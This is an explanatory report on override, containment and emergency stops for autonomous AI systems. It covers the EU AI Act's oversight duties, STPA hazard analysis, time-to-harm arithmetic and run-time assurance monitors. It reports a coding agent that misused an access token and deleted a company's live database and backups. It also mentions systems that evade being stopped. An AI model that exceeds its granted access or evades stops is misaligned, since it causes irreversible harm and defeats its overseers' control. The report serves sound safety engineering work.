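# Human Override and Containment of Autonomous AI Systems in Aviation, Medicine and Finance

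## What the protective layers are and what the law asks of them

People use override and containment to limit, monitor, slow and stop autonomous systems. Here, an autonomous system means a system that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Aviation, medicine and finance have relied on such systems for decades, including autopilots that hold a course, infusion pumps that adjust doses and trading programs that buy and sell. Newer systems use AI models whose behaviour their builders cannot fully specify in advance. The protections are partly engineering and partly law, because the means of stopping a system must work and someone must have the authority to use it.

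### A payment agent and its four layers

Some accounts departments pay their suppliers using software agents, which are programs built on a language model that can operate other software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) describes an agent that extracts the data from a PDF invoice, checks them against the purchase order, routes the invoice for approval and triggers the payment. Suppose a company has dropped the approval step for small invoices, and an update to the PDF reader shifts a column, so the agent takes the wrong figure as the amount due. No single payment looks absurd, and the agent makes thirty a minute. If a clerk needs twenty minutes to notice the problem, find the right colleague and shut the agent off, six hundred payments will have gone out.

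The amount of damage depends on two durations. *Time to harm* runs from the first wrong action to damage that the company cannot accept or undo, and may be only a few seconds if the bank settles instantly. *Intervention time* is how long it takes for people to detect the fault, decide what to do and send the command, and for the command to take effect. Here, that is twenty minutes. If intervention time is longer than time to harm, a person with a stop button cannot prevent the first losses, so another protection is needed to prevent them.

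A *containment boundary* is a limit on what the system can do that is enforced from outside the system. For example, the bank might refuse any payment from the agent above €5,000, or to any payee not on a list. The same rule written into the agent's instructions would not count, because an agent that misreads invoices may also misread or ignore the rule. Nannini and colleagues likewise argue that limits on an agent's access rights belong outside the generative model. A sensible boundary matches the *operating domain*, which is the set of conditions under which the builders have shown that the system works and the company allows it to run, such as invoices in euros from known suppliers.

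*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, the system or its surroundings that makes past evidence of safety unreliable. The shifted column is drift in the inputs. A monitor that compares today's average payment per supplier with last quarter's could raise an alarm within minutes, even though every payment is below the bank's ceiling.

*Deliberate friction* is a delay, limit or approval step that designers add so that people can catch errors before they take effect. The company might hold every first payment to a new bank account for 24 hours. Friction lengthens the time to harm instead of shortening the intervention time. The hold would also delay correct payments to new accounts.

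*Override* means that a person replaces or cancels the system's action while it runs, as when the clerk cancels one payment. An *emergency stop*, often called a kill switch, ends all the system's activity; here it might revoke the agent's bank credentials. Either should leave the system in a *safe state*, a condition people can put it in and leave it in without causing harm. The obvious safe state for a payment agent is one in which no more money goes out, but if wages are due tomorrow, that state is safe for only a day. Designers can also automate the intervention. In *run-time assurance*, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and, when a limit is near, hands control to a simple trusted fallback, the *recovery function*. For example, a short program with fixed rules could take over from the agent and pay only the wages and the rent.

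A clerk who approves each invoice is *in the loop*, while one who watches a dashboard and can step in is *on the loop*. Both are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail. Both can also be misled by faulty data. If the approval screen displays the amount that the faulty PDF reader extracted, the clerk will approve the wrong figure in good faith, and a drift monitor fed by the same reader may miss the fault too. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several protective layers at once.

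### How a regulated sector differs

A company that makes flight controls or insulin pumps must get approval before its product is used, and a significant change can require new approval. Someone must be named as responsible for the system, and operators or makers must report serious incidents. By contrast, a vendor of ordinary office software can release it when the vendor judges it ready and replace the model behind it overnight. The vendor doesn't have to report failures to any authority unless a contract or a law, such as data protection law, requires it.

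The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, extends this pattern to uses of AI that had no such regime. It divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 16 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have it undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and take corrective action when needed. For many stand-alone systems, the provider may carry out the assessment itself, without approval from an outside body. A "substantial modification", roughly a later change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, requires a new assessment.

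That last rule is hard to apply to software agents, which adjust their behaviour as they work. Nannini and colleagues find it hard to draw the line between adaptation that the provider anticipated and substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. On that reading, a provider needs drift sensing to sell such an agent lawfully.

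### Article 14, duty by duty

The Act's rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Paying invoices is not on the list, but Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that does so as high-risk if it also evaluates creditworthiness. The Act classifies stand-alone systems by their purpose and area of use, not by how fast they can move money. The oversight rules in Article 14 may therefore not cover an agent that could empty a company's account, although they cover one that scores loan applicants. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so adding a human approver would not change the classification.

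Suppose the company is a lender whose agent assesses individual applicants and pays out the loans it grants. Article 14 requires the agent's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the agent's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the agent, where technically feasible, or specify one for the lender to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended to July 2026, lists five things that the agent must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

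They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. The lender's staff would need to know, for instance, that the provider tested the agent on salaried applicants and hardly at all on the self-employed, and they would need a display that would show a sudden rise in approvals.

They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The wording is mild enough that a provider could argue that a warning in the manual and a training module satisfy it. This point does not require anyone to measure whether staff catch wrong scores.

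They must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A score of 640 means little to a loan officer who does not know the scale or which facts affected the score.

Human overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is easy when the system only displays a score. Once an agent has paid out a loan, reversing the decision means getting the money back from the borrower, which no interface can guarantee.

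Finally, they must be able to intervene in the operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this list rests on the naive assumptions that overseers can follow what an agent is doing in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The objection is strong against the duties to reverse and to stop, but weaker against the rest. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" gives a provider some room where a measure is impossible, but it also lets the provider of a very fast system argue that a meaningful stop was never proportionate. A builder would do better to change the system so that a stop is possible, for example by holding each payout for an hour.

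Article 14 leaves open whether a person should be in the loop or on the loop. The Article itself requires an approval step only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that sending every agent action to a human reviewer may seem safe, but it complies with the Article's wording while defeating its purpose.

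Of the four layers, Article 14 directly addresses override and the emergency stop, and partly addresses drift through the duty to enable monitoring. The Act gives containment less prominence. As *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes, recital 73 refers to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which is close to the definition of a containment boundary, but recitals guide interpretation and create no duties. Nannini and colleagues infer a similar limit from the Act's cybersecurity requirement, reasoning that any standard putting it into practice for agents that use tools must cover how the architecture restricts their privileges.

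### What the deployer must do

A stop button is of little use if nobody thinks it is their job to press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Everyone present was allowed to stop the escalator, but no rider was responsible for doing so. Perez recounts that surveillance video shows riders passing the man for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later.

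Article 26 of the AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the lender, "authority" would have to mean that an officer can halt payouts on a Friday evening without a director's approval. The 2026 amendment softened the Act's general duty to train staff in AI, but as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out, these more specific duties for high-risk systems remain.

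The deployer must also use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as defined in the Act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial law fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

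Under this arrangement, the deployer's monitoring depends on the quality of the provider's instructions. If the provider never says which figures indicate a problem, the lender can follow the instructions and still miss the drift.

### What the Act leaves open

Neither the stop requirement nor the duty to suspend sets a time limit. A provider could ship a stop that takes effect after an hour and point out that Article 14 doesn't rule it out. The stronger reading is that a stop that takes effect only after the harm has occurred fails the requirement of *effective* oversight, since paragraph 2 says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risk. But a court or an authority would have to draw that conclusion.

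Perez lists further gaps in the Act: who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, how to deal with a system that resists or evades being stopped, and who is accountable if no one acts in time. The Act also does not state the conditions under which operation may resume. Public authorities can order a system off the market or out of service, but they cannot directly stop it in operation; that power lies with the overseer and the deployer.

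Even so, the European rule is among the more developed. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam requires developers and providers to correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and also lets the competent agencies order a suspension.

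Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, no stop took place. In 632 cases a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority rather than technical means. Perez acknowledges that the 506 figure depends on a choice to code harms such as deepfakes as legal gaps. For physical harms and for agents the pattern reversed, and the capacity to stop was mostly missing. Someone building a payment agent or a drug pump should probably worry about the stopping mechanism first.

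### The dates, and the standard that is not ready

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. Both were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply from **2 December 2027** to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the lender's agent, and from **2 August 2028** to high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Aviation is on a separate list, for which sector law will later adopt corresponding requirements.

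A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption applies by type and model, so a provider can keep selling units of an unchanged design. A lender that installs its agent in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to meet these requirements.

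The amendment gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal lists it, authorities presume that a system that conforms to it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. By 21 October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

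The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open to public comment until 7 October 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry from DIN, the German standards institute. The table of contents that DIN published covers several of the points that the Act does not address. It has clauses on "reaction timeframe" and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It distinguishes between retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, and it includes functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for the transition to a safe state. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the Act mentions only awareness of it. All of this could change before the final version.

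Other guidance, with less legal weight, exists or is being drafted. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14. An international draft, listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), finished its public comment period in February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. In the meantime, a provider has to work out its own time to harm and intervention time, choose a stop that fits between them, and record its reasons, because the Act requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures.

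## Finding what must be stoppable, and how fast

Before a company chooses limits and stop buttons for its payment agent, it needs to know which of the agent's actions could do serious harm and how much time people would have to step in. It can identify the harmful actions through hazard analysis and work out most of the timing with arithmetic. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets it out in four steps.

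### From losses to unsafe commands

Analysts begin by identifying *losses*, the outcomes that stakeholders would find unacceptable. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this by listing the stakeholders, asking what each values and inverting the answers. Suppliers value being paid on time, so late payment is a loss. The company values its money, so a payment it cannot recover is another.

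The next step is to list the *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, "the company is paying amounts it does not owe" is a hazard, and "the PDF reader has shifted a column" is one possible cause of it. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of this step because naming one early makes it easy to overlook the others. They suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the company must pay only what it owes. A further constraint requires someone or something to detect any overpayment that still happens and limit the loss.

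The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that the controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents. Here the agent sends instructions to the bank, the clerk can hold payments or stop the agent, and the finance director sets the clerk's rules. Every controller acts on a *process model*, its picture of what is going on, which may be wrong. The diagram alone can expose a flaw, such as a fraud desk at the bank that can see strange payments but cannot stop the agent or reach the clerk.

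In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. There are four ways: nobody gives the command when it is needed, someone gives it when they should not, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if it has a duration, it ends too soon or lasts too long.

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Too early, too late or out of order | Ended too soon or held too long |
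|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice (agent) | A valid invoice falls due and the agent does not pay it | The agent pays an amount the company does not owe | The agent pays before the goods arrive | Not applicable |
| Hold payments to a supplier (clerk) | A supplier's bank details change without confirmation and the clerk places no hold | The clerk holds payments that are in order and due today | The clerk places the hold after the money has gone | The clerk lifts the hold before confirming the details, or forgets to lift it |
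| Stop the agent (clerk) | The agent is overpaying and the clerk lets it run | The clerk stops a healthy agent in the middle of the wage run | The clerk stops the agent after losses have passed what the company can bear | Not applicable |

A full entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard it leads to. The context matters most, because stopping the agent can be right in some situations and hazardous in others. Analysts must also record an unsafe command even where a safeguard already exists. The bank's payment limit may catch an overpayment, but STPA assumes the worst case, in which the limit is set wrongly or does not work.

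The fourth step looks for *loss scenarios*, the reasons any of this might happen. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. The clerk may stop the agent late because the dashboard refreshes only every 15 minutes, or because the rules require a manager's consent. Others explain why a correct command might have no effect. The clerk may press stop promptly, but the bank has already accepted a batch of 200 instructions and pays them anyway.

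### Harm without a failed part

Older methods look for possible failures. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both suit valves and pumps, whose failures follow statistical patterns. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail in that way, and that many accidents involve no failure.

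One of their examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The aircraft's logic therefore kept the thrust reversers from deploying, as it was designed to do in flight. The pilots, who expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment. A search for a broken component would find little, but STPA readily describes the accident as a command given in the wrong context by a crew whose process model did not match the aircraft's state.

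Software agents cause the same kind of harm. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent with tools to list events, change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, giving the appointment as the reason. Each tool works as intended, but together they leak private medical information. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

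The size of STPA's advantage in practice is less certain. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are teaching their own method, and one independent test supports only half of the claim. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart applied STPA, fault trees and failure modes analysis to safety-critical software. STPA was the most effective at identifying safety requirements, but it also took the longest. Students who have just learned a method may be slow at it, so the result is weak evidence about experienced teams. A company using STPA for the first time should still plan for it to take longer.

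The more serious weakness is that two competent analysts can reach different results. Much of the variation comes from the control structure, because people draw the system from their own point of view and every later step builds on the drawing. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests that fixed steps for deriving the diagram, and a minimum set of unsafe commands and causes to consider, make the results more repeatable, though it did not test this with several analysts. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 experts use CAST (a related method for investigating accidents) and two rival methods. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, although agreement between different analysts on the same case was significantly higher with CAST.

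An STPA report is therefore poor evidence that a list of hazards is complete. A sensible precaution is to have two people draw the control structure separately and settle their differences before anyone lists unsafe commands. If only one diagram includes the bank's batch queue, comparing the two reveals a possible omission that neither would show on its own.

### Who may pause a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to the harder case of an AI developer whose own agents write and run code inside the company. They modelled a generic developer based on enacted law and on what companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published. In the model, the agents run under restrictions, automated systems monitor their activity, people review code before it joins the shared codebase,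 and most commands outside a permitted list need human approval. They examined what could still go wrong with these protections in place.

The STPA diagram has three controllers (an oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent) above the company's codebase. One of the eight hazards is that the agent acts faster than the overseers can detect a problem and intervene. One of the unsafe commands is a shutdown that the oversight team issues too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. The listed causes are a slow approval procedure, an alert waiting in a queue, or another automated system that has already picked up the bad code.

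The model uses a review delay of about 30 minutes, a figure from OpenAI's account of its own monitoring. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 180 in that time. The true delay may be longer, because the 30 minutes start when an interaction ends, and agents in the model may work alone for hours or even a day. The monitor's warning can also arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code. However, the model also includes classifiers that block some risky actions immediately.

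Carlucci and colleagues also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which involves checking documents about how an organisation plans to operate for commands that lack an owner or feedback. They found four commands with no named owner. The published material describes a power to pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model, but does not say who holds it. It also does not say who maintains the policy on what the model may access, assesses catastrophic risk or reports incidents to the regulator. Carlucci and colleagues note that developers may have assigned these responsibilities internally without disclosing it.

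The study also found that an executive safety officer may expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but that the sources name nobody with the matching power to contract it. That finding is somewhat too broad, because the study's own table of control relationships has the same officer deciding whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap concerns a model already in use that people have begun to distrust. At the escalator in Davis station, everyone was allowed to press the button, but nobody was responsible for doing so. A simple remedy is to list a named person and a deputy next to every stop command in the control structure.

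The remaining method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, traces how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to harm even when every control works as designed. It identified permissions, reviews and alert thresholds that loosen together under pressure to get work done.

These findings all rest on published descriptions, not on observation of a working laboratory, and the study does not rank its hazards by likelihood or severity. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance of the model sorted them into about thirty types. Using a language model adds another source of variation. The rules for AI-assisted STPA in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) require the model to disclose when the same input may produce a different analysis, and to recommend repeated runs where that matters.

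### The time test

An STPA entry of the "too late" kind needs a number. The handbook's own example, about automatic brakes, leaves it as a blank to fill in later. Carlucci and colleagues write that the delay in oversight must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a duration with a speed and so cannot be checked as it stands. A usable test compares two durations, intervention time and time to harm:

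**detection + decision + command + effect < time to harm**

The decision stage includes working out the cause, finding the person with authority and getting their agreement. The effect stage lasts until the last harmful action has stopped, including any already queued.

Process engineers have long used a version of this test. They call time to harm *process safety time*. Following an international standard, EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. For an automatic plant shutdown, Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, adds the response times of the sensor, the logic unit and the final element, often a valve. The total must be less than the process safety time minus an allowance for error in the trip setting.

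Dearden starts timing when the process reaches the trip point, because nobody may know when the fault began. That is reasonable in a plant with a fixed trip point but risky to copy in an office. A company that starts timing when the alarm sounds leaves out detection, often the longest part, and will believe it can stop its agent in three minutes when it needs thirteen. If it does start at the alarm, it has to subtract the damage done before the alarm from the total loss it can tolerate.

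The response should also leave a margin, and a common rule of thumb is that it should take no more than half of the process safety time. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary and calculates that a response that slows by about 7 per cent a year, compounded, will use up the margin in ten years. Valves slow down because they foul and stick. Human responses also slow down as alerts multiply and experienced staff leave, and there is no reason to expect a steady 7 per cent a year.

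Faster detection can also trigger more responses to faults that do not exist. *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues written partly at NASA, explains the trade-off for spacecraft, where a threshold closer to normal behaviour catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. For a payment agent, false alarms mean late wages and annoyed suppliers, and after enough of them a clerk stops believing the alarm.

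### How much can be lost before the stop

A single payment rarely ruins a company. The harm accumulates, and a simple product gives its size:

**exposure = action rate × intervention time × loss per action**

Suppose the company has grown and its agent makes 40 payments a minute, each for £500. If stopping it takes 16 minutes and every payment in that time is wrong, the agent sends 40 × 16 = 640 wrong payments, worth £320,000.

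Now suppose the company can tolerate a loss of £50,000, which is 100 payments. At 40 payments a minute, the agent reaches that loss in 2.5 minutes. This is the time to harm, and the number that belongs in the blank. The company can cut its intervention time to 2.5 minutes, or keep it at 16 minutes and slow the agent to 100 ÷ 16 = 6.25 payments a minute. It can also combine the two, since 20 payments a minute with a five-minute stop gives the same £50,000 loss.

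Whether it is easier to stop the agent sooner or to slow it down depends on how the 16 minutes are spent. Suppose detecting the fault takes ten minutes, deciding to stop the agent takes four, and sending the command and having it take effect take one each. Removing the decision would still leave 12 minutes. To get down to 2.5, the company would need a monitor that notices the fault almost at once and probably one that stops the agent without asking anyone. Slowing the agent may cause little trouble. A day's 3,000 invoices take 75 minutes at 40 a minute and eight hours at 6.25, which is acceptable if nothing is due before the evening. The same slowdown would not work for an agent that has to react to market prices.

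The formula is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If one payment in ten is wrong, the loss over 16 minutes is £32,000, well within the limit. But such a fault is harder to spot, and if it takes an hour to stop, the loss is £120,000. Payments that average £500 may also include an occasional £60,000 invoice, which would exceed the limit on its own. If the company runs three copies of the agent with the same PDF reader, it should add their rates together, because one fault will probably affect all three.

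### Caps and reversible actions

A cap on the total makes the loss depend less on how quickly anyone reacts. If the bank refuses further payments once the agent has sent £50,000 in an hour, the loss after 16 minutes is £50,000 instead of £320,000. If the cap resets on the hour, though, a fault that begins two and a half minutes earlier lets the agent send £50,000 before the reset and another £50,000 just after it. Counting payments over the most recent 60 minutes prevents this, but a fault that nobody notices for three hours can still cost around £150,000.

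This cap would also halt the agent after two and a half minutes of correct work, because the agent normally handles £20,000 a minute. To be usable, the cap would have to apply only to riskier payments, such as those to new bank accounts, or the agent would have to run more slowly. The section on adding delays and approvals covers how designers cap rates. A limit on each payment has the same problem, because keeping 640 payments within £50,000 would mean allowing none above about £78.

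Reversibility lowers the other part of the formula, the loss per action. Suppose the company can recover 90 per cent of the money it pays by mistake, at a cost of £10 in staff time per payment. Each wrong payment then costs £60 instead of £500, and the 640 payments cost £38,400. The time to harm is now nearly 21 minutes, so the 16-minute stop passes, although it would fail the rule of thumb about using only half of that time.

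The 90 per cent recovery rate is the figure most open to doubt. It may hold for long-standing suppliers who want to keep the company's custom, but be close to zero for a fraudster who empties the account within the hour. Since STPA works from the worst case, the analyst should use the recovery rate for the payees most likely to be involved in the fault. There may also be a deadline for reversing payments. If the company can cancel any payment within 20 minutes of making it, stopping the agent after 16 minutes prevents the whole loss, provided that the stop also cancels pending payments. If the limit is ten minutes, the payments from the first six minutes, worth £120,000, can no longer be cancelled.

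The formula doesn't help with actions that can cause serious harm the first time they are taken. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent was working on a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, as reported in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent misused a powerful access token and deleted the live database and its backups with a single command, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

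Deleting a database is normally reversible because there is a backup. Here the same command deleted the database and its backup, so an analyst who had marked deletion as reversible would have been wrong. Analysts should check whether an action, or the fault behind it, can also destroy the means of undoing it. If it can, monitoring by a clerk or dashboard will be too slow, and the agent must either lack the power to take that action or wait until someone approves it.

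## Setting limits the system cannot cross

Protection against actions as fast as the PocketOS deletion has to work without waiting for a person. Aviation engineers build this protection with run-time assurance, which uses a trusted monitor and a fallback. The main reference is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM.

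### The five parts

A neural network might steer a delivery drone over a field beside a motorway, but nobody can prove that it will always turn back before it reaches the road. F3269 calls such a component the *complex function*, a term that covers any hardware or software whose makers have not shown, by the usual aviation methods, that it works as intended. This includes off-the-shelf parts with no available source code.

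Four trusted parts surround the network. The *input manager* checks the sensor data and passes on only what is consistent. For example, it should reject a position reading 300 metres away from the one a second earlier, because the drone cannot fly that fast. The *safety monitor* compares the checked data with the limits. It can monitor the drone's behaviour, the network's commands or both. The *switch* passes one set of commands to the motors, normally the network's. When the monitor detects trouble, it signals the switch to use the commands of the *recovery function*, in this case a short program that makes the drone brake and hover.

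A person can also be the complex function or a recovery function. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's 2021 edition, describes a machine-learning autopilot with two fallbacks. The first is automatic. The second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the controls.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the design to the *simplex architecture*, a term that Seto and co-workers proposed in 1998. In 2001 Lui Sha described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". The fallback can be much worse at the job than the function it replaces. For example, a program that only makes a delivery drone brake and hover cannot complete a delivery, but it is short enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

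This separation also makes updates easier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety check does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not repeat it each time the controller changes. The drone's maker could retrain the network every month. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. A drone that has to be stopped at the boundary forty times a flight is of little use, and each stop is another chance for the trusted parts to fail.

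### What the trusted parts must cover

Under F3269's coverage rule, designers first set out the conditions in which the complex function is meant to work, such as its range of speeds. For every operating point within that range, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid operation at that point. For the drone, the analysis might begin like this:

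| Condition | Monitor | Recovery function | May the drone fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light wind, satellite positioning works | Measures distance to the boundary | Brake and hover | Yes |
| Light wind, no satellite signal | None, because the distance is unknown | Brake and hover | Only with a second source of position |
| Wind too strong for hovering | Measures distance to the boundary | None, because the drone drifts | No |
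| Battery nearly empty | Reads the battery level | Land at once | Only where the ground below is clear |

The drone must stay on the ground in a strong wind because its simpler fallback program cannot cope, even though the network may be able to fly well. The operating domain is therefore limited to conditions that both programs can handle.

The trusted parts must also be built to a high standard. Aviation grades functions by the consequences of failure, from level A for catastrophic to level D for minor, and developers must provide more evidence for functions whose failure would be more severe. Nagarajan and colleagues state that the parts that bound a complex function must meet the level the function itself would otherwise have needed. For example, if the steering would have been level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must also be level A.

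The maker no longer claims that the network is reliable, so the trusted parts alone must prevent an accident when it fails. With a level D monitor, there would be only level D evidence that a catastrophic hazard is controlled. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues accept in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that this design can lower the level required of the complex function, but the monitor must still meet the highest level. The saving comes from proving a small program instead of a large one.

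### Where to put the threshold

F3269 distinguishes two limits. The *predefined bounds* mark the edge of what is acceptable, and ASTM counts any violation of them as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The monitor acts earlier, at the *trigger threshold*.

The fallback must take over before the system reaches its safety limit, because a system can still be within that limit when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from there on. A common method is to calculate the set of recoverable states and shrink it by the furthest the system could move in one time step.

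Suppose the drone is flying straight at the boundary at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It takes 0.5 seconds from the sensor reading until the brakes take effect, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. The threshold is then:

**speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error**

**20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) + 5 = 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres**

The monitor must order the drone to brake when the measured distance to the boundary is 65 metres. At full speed, the drone would cover that distance in 3.25 seconds. Stopping takes 5.5 seconds, but the drone still stops in time because it slows down as it brakes. For a moving vehicle, designers should therefore compare distances as well as the durations used in the hazard analysis.

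The half-second has several components. The standard's first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), separates the delays in processing sensor data, in the monitor's decision and before the recovery function starts to move the aircraft. It then adds the time for the manoeuvre and, where the risk assessment requires one, a safety buffer.

Each component of the delay should be a worst-case value. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, built a monitor and switch for a wheeled robot and measured an average decision time of 0.028 milliseconds and a worst case of 4.13, nearly 150 times as long. The drone would travel only 8 centimetres even in that worst case. Most of its half-second delay would probably come from the sensors and motors.

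Speed affects the threshold most, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s the threshold is 132.5 metres, and at 5 m/s it is less than 11 metres. A fixed 65-metre strip around the edge of a field 400 metres square would take up 54 per cent of its area. F3269 allows the threshold to vary, so the monitor could recalculate it from the current speed and let the drone work near the edge as long as it flies slowly.

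The braking figure is the easiest to get wrong. If a heavy parcel reduces braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs almost 82 metres. With the threshold still at 65 metres, it would overshoot the boundary by nearly 12 metres even with a perfect position reading. The designer should use the weakest braking anywhere in the operating domain, or narrow the domain. However, Jäger and colleagues note that underestimating what the fallback can handle reduces performance, because the monitor intervenes too soon.

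### Handing control back

Once the drone is hovering safely, the monitor could return control to the network. If it does so immediately, the network may fly the drone toward the boundary again, and the drone will keep braking and advancing until its battery runs out. Engineers call this rapid switching between the monitor and the network *chattering*.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching too often between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. A simple remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, a period for which the fallback must stay in control so that the system can settle.

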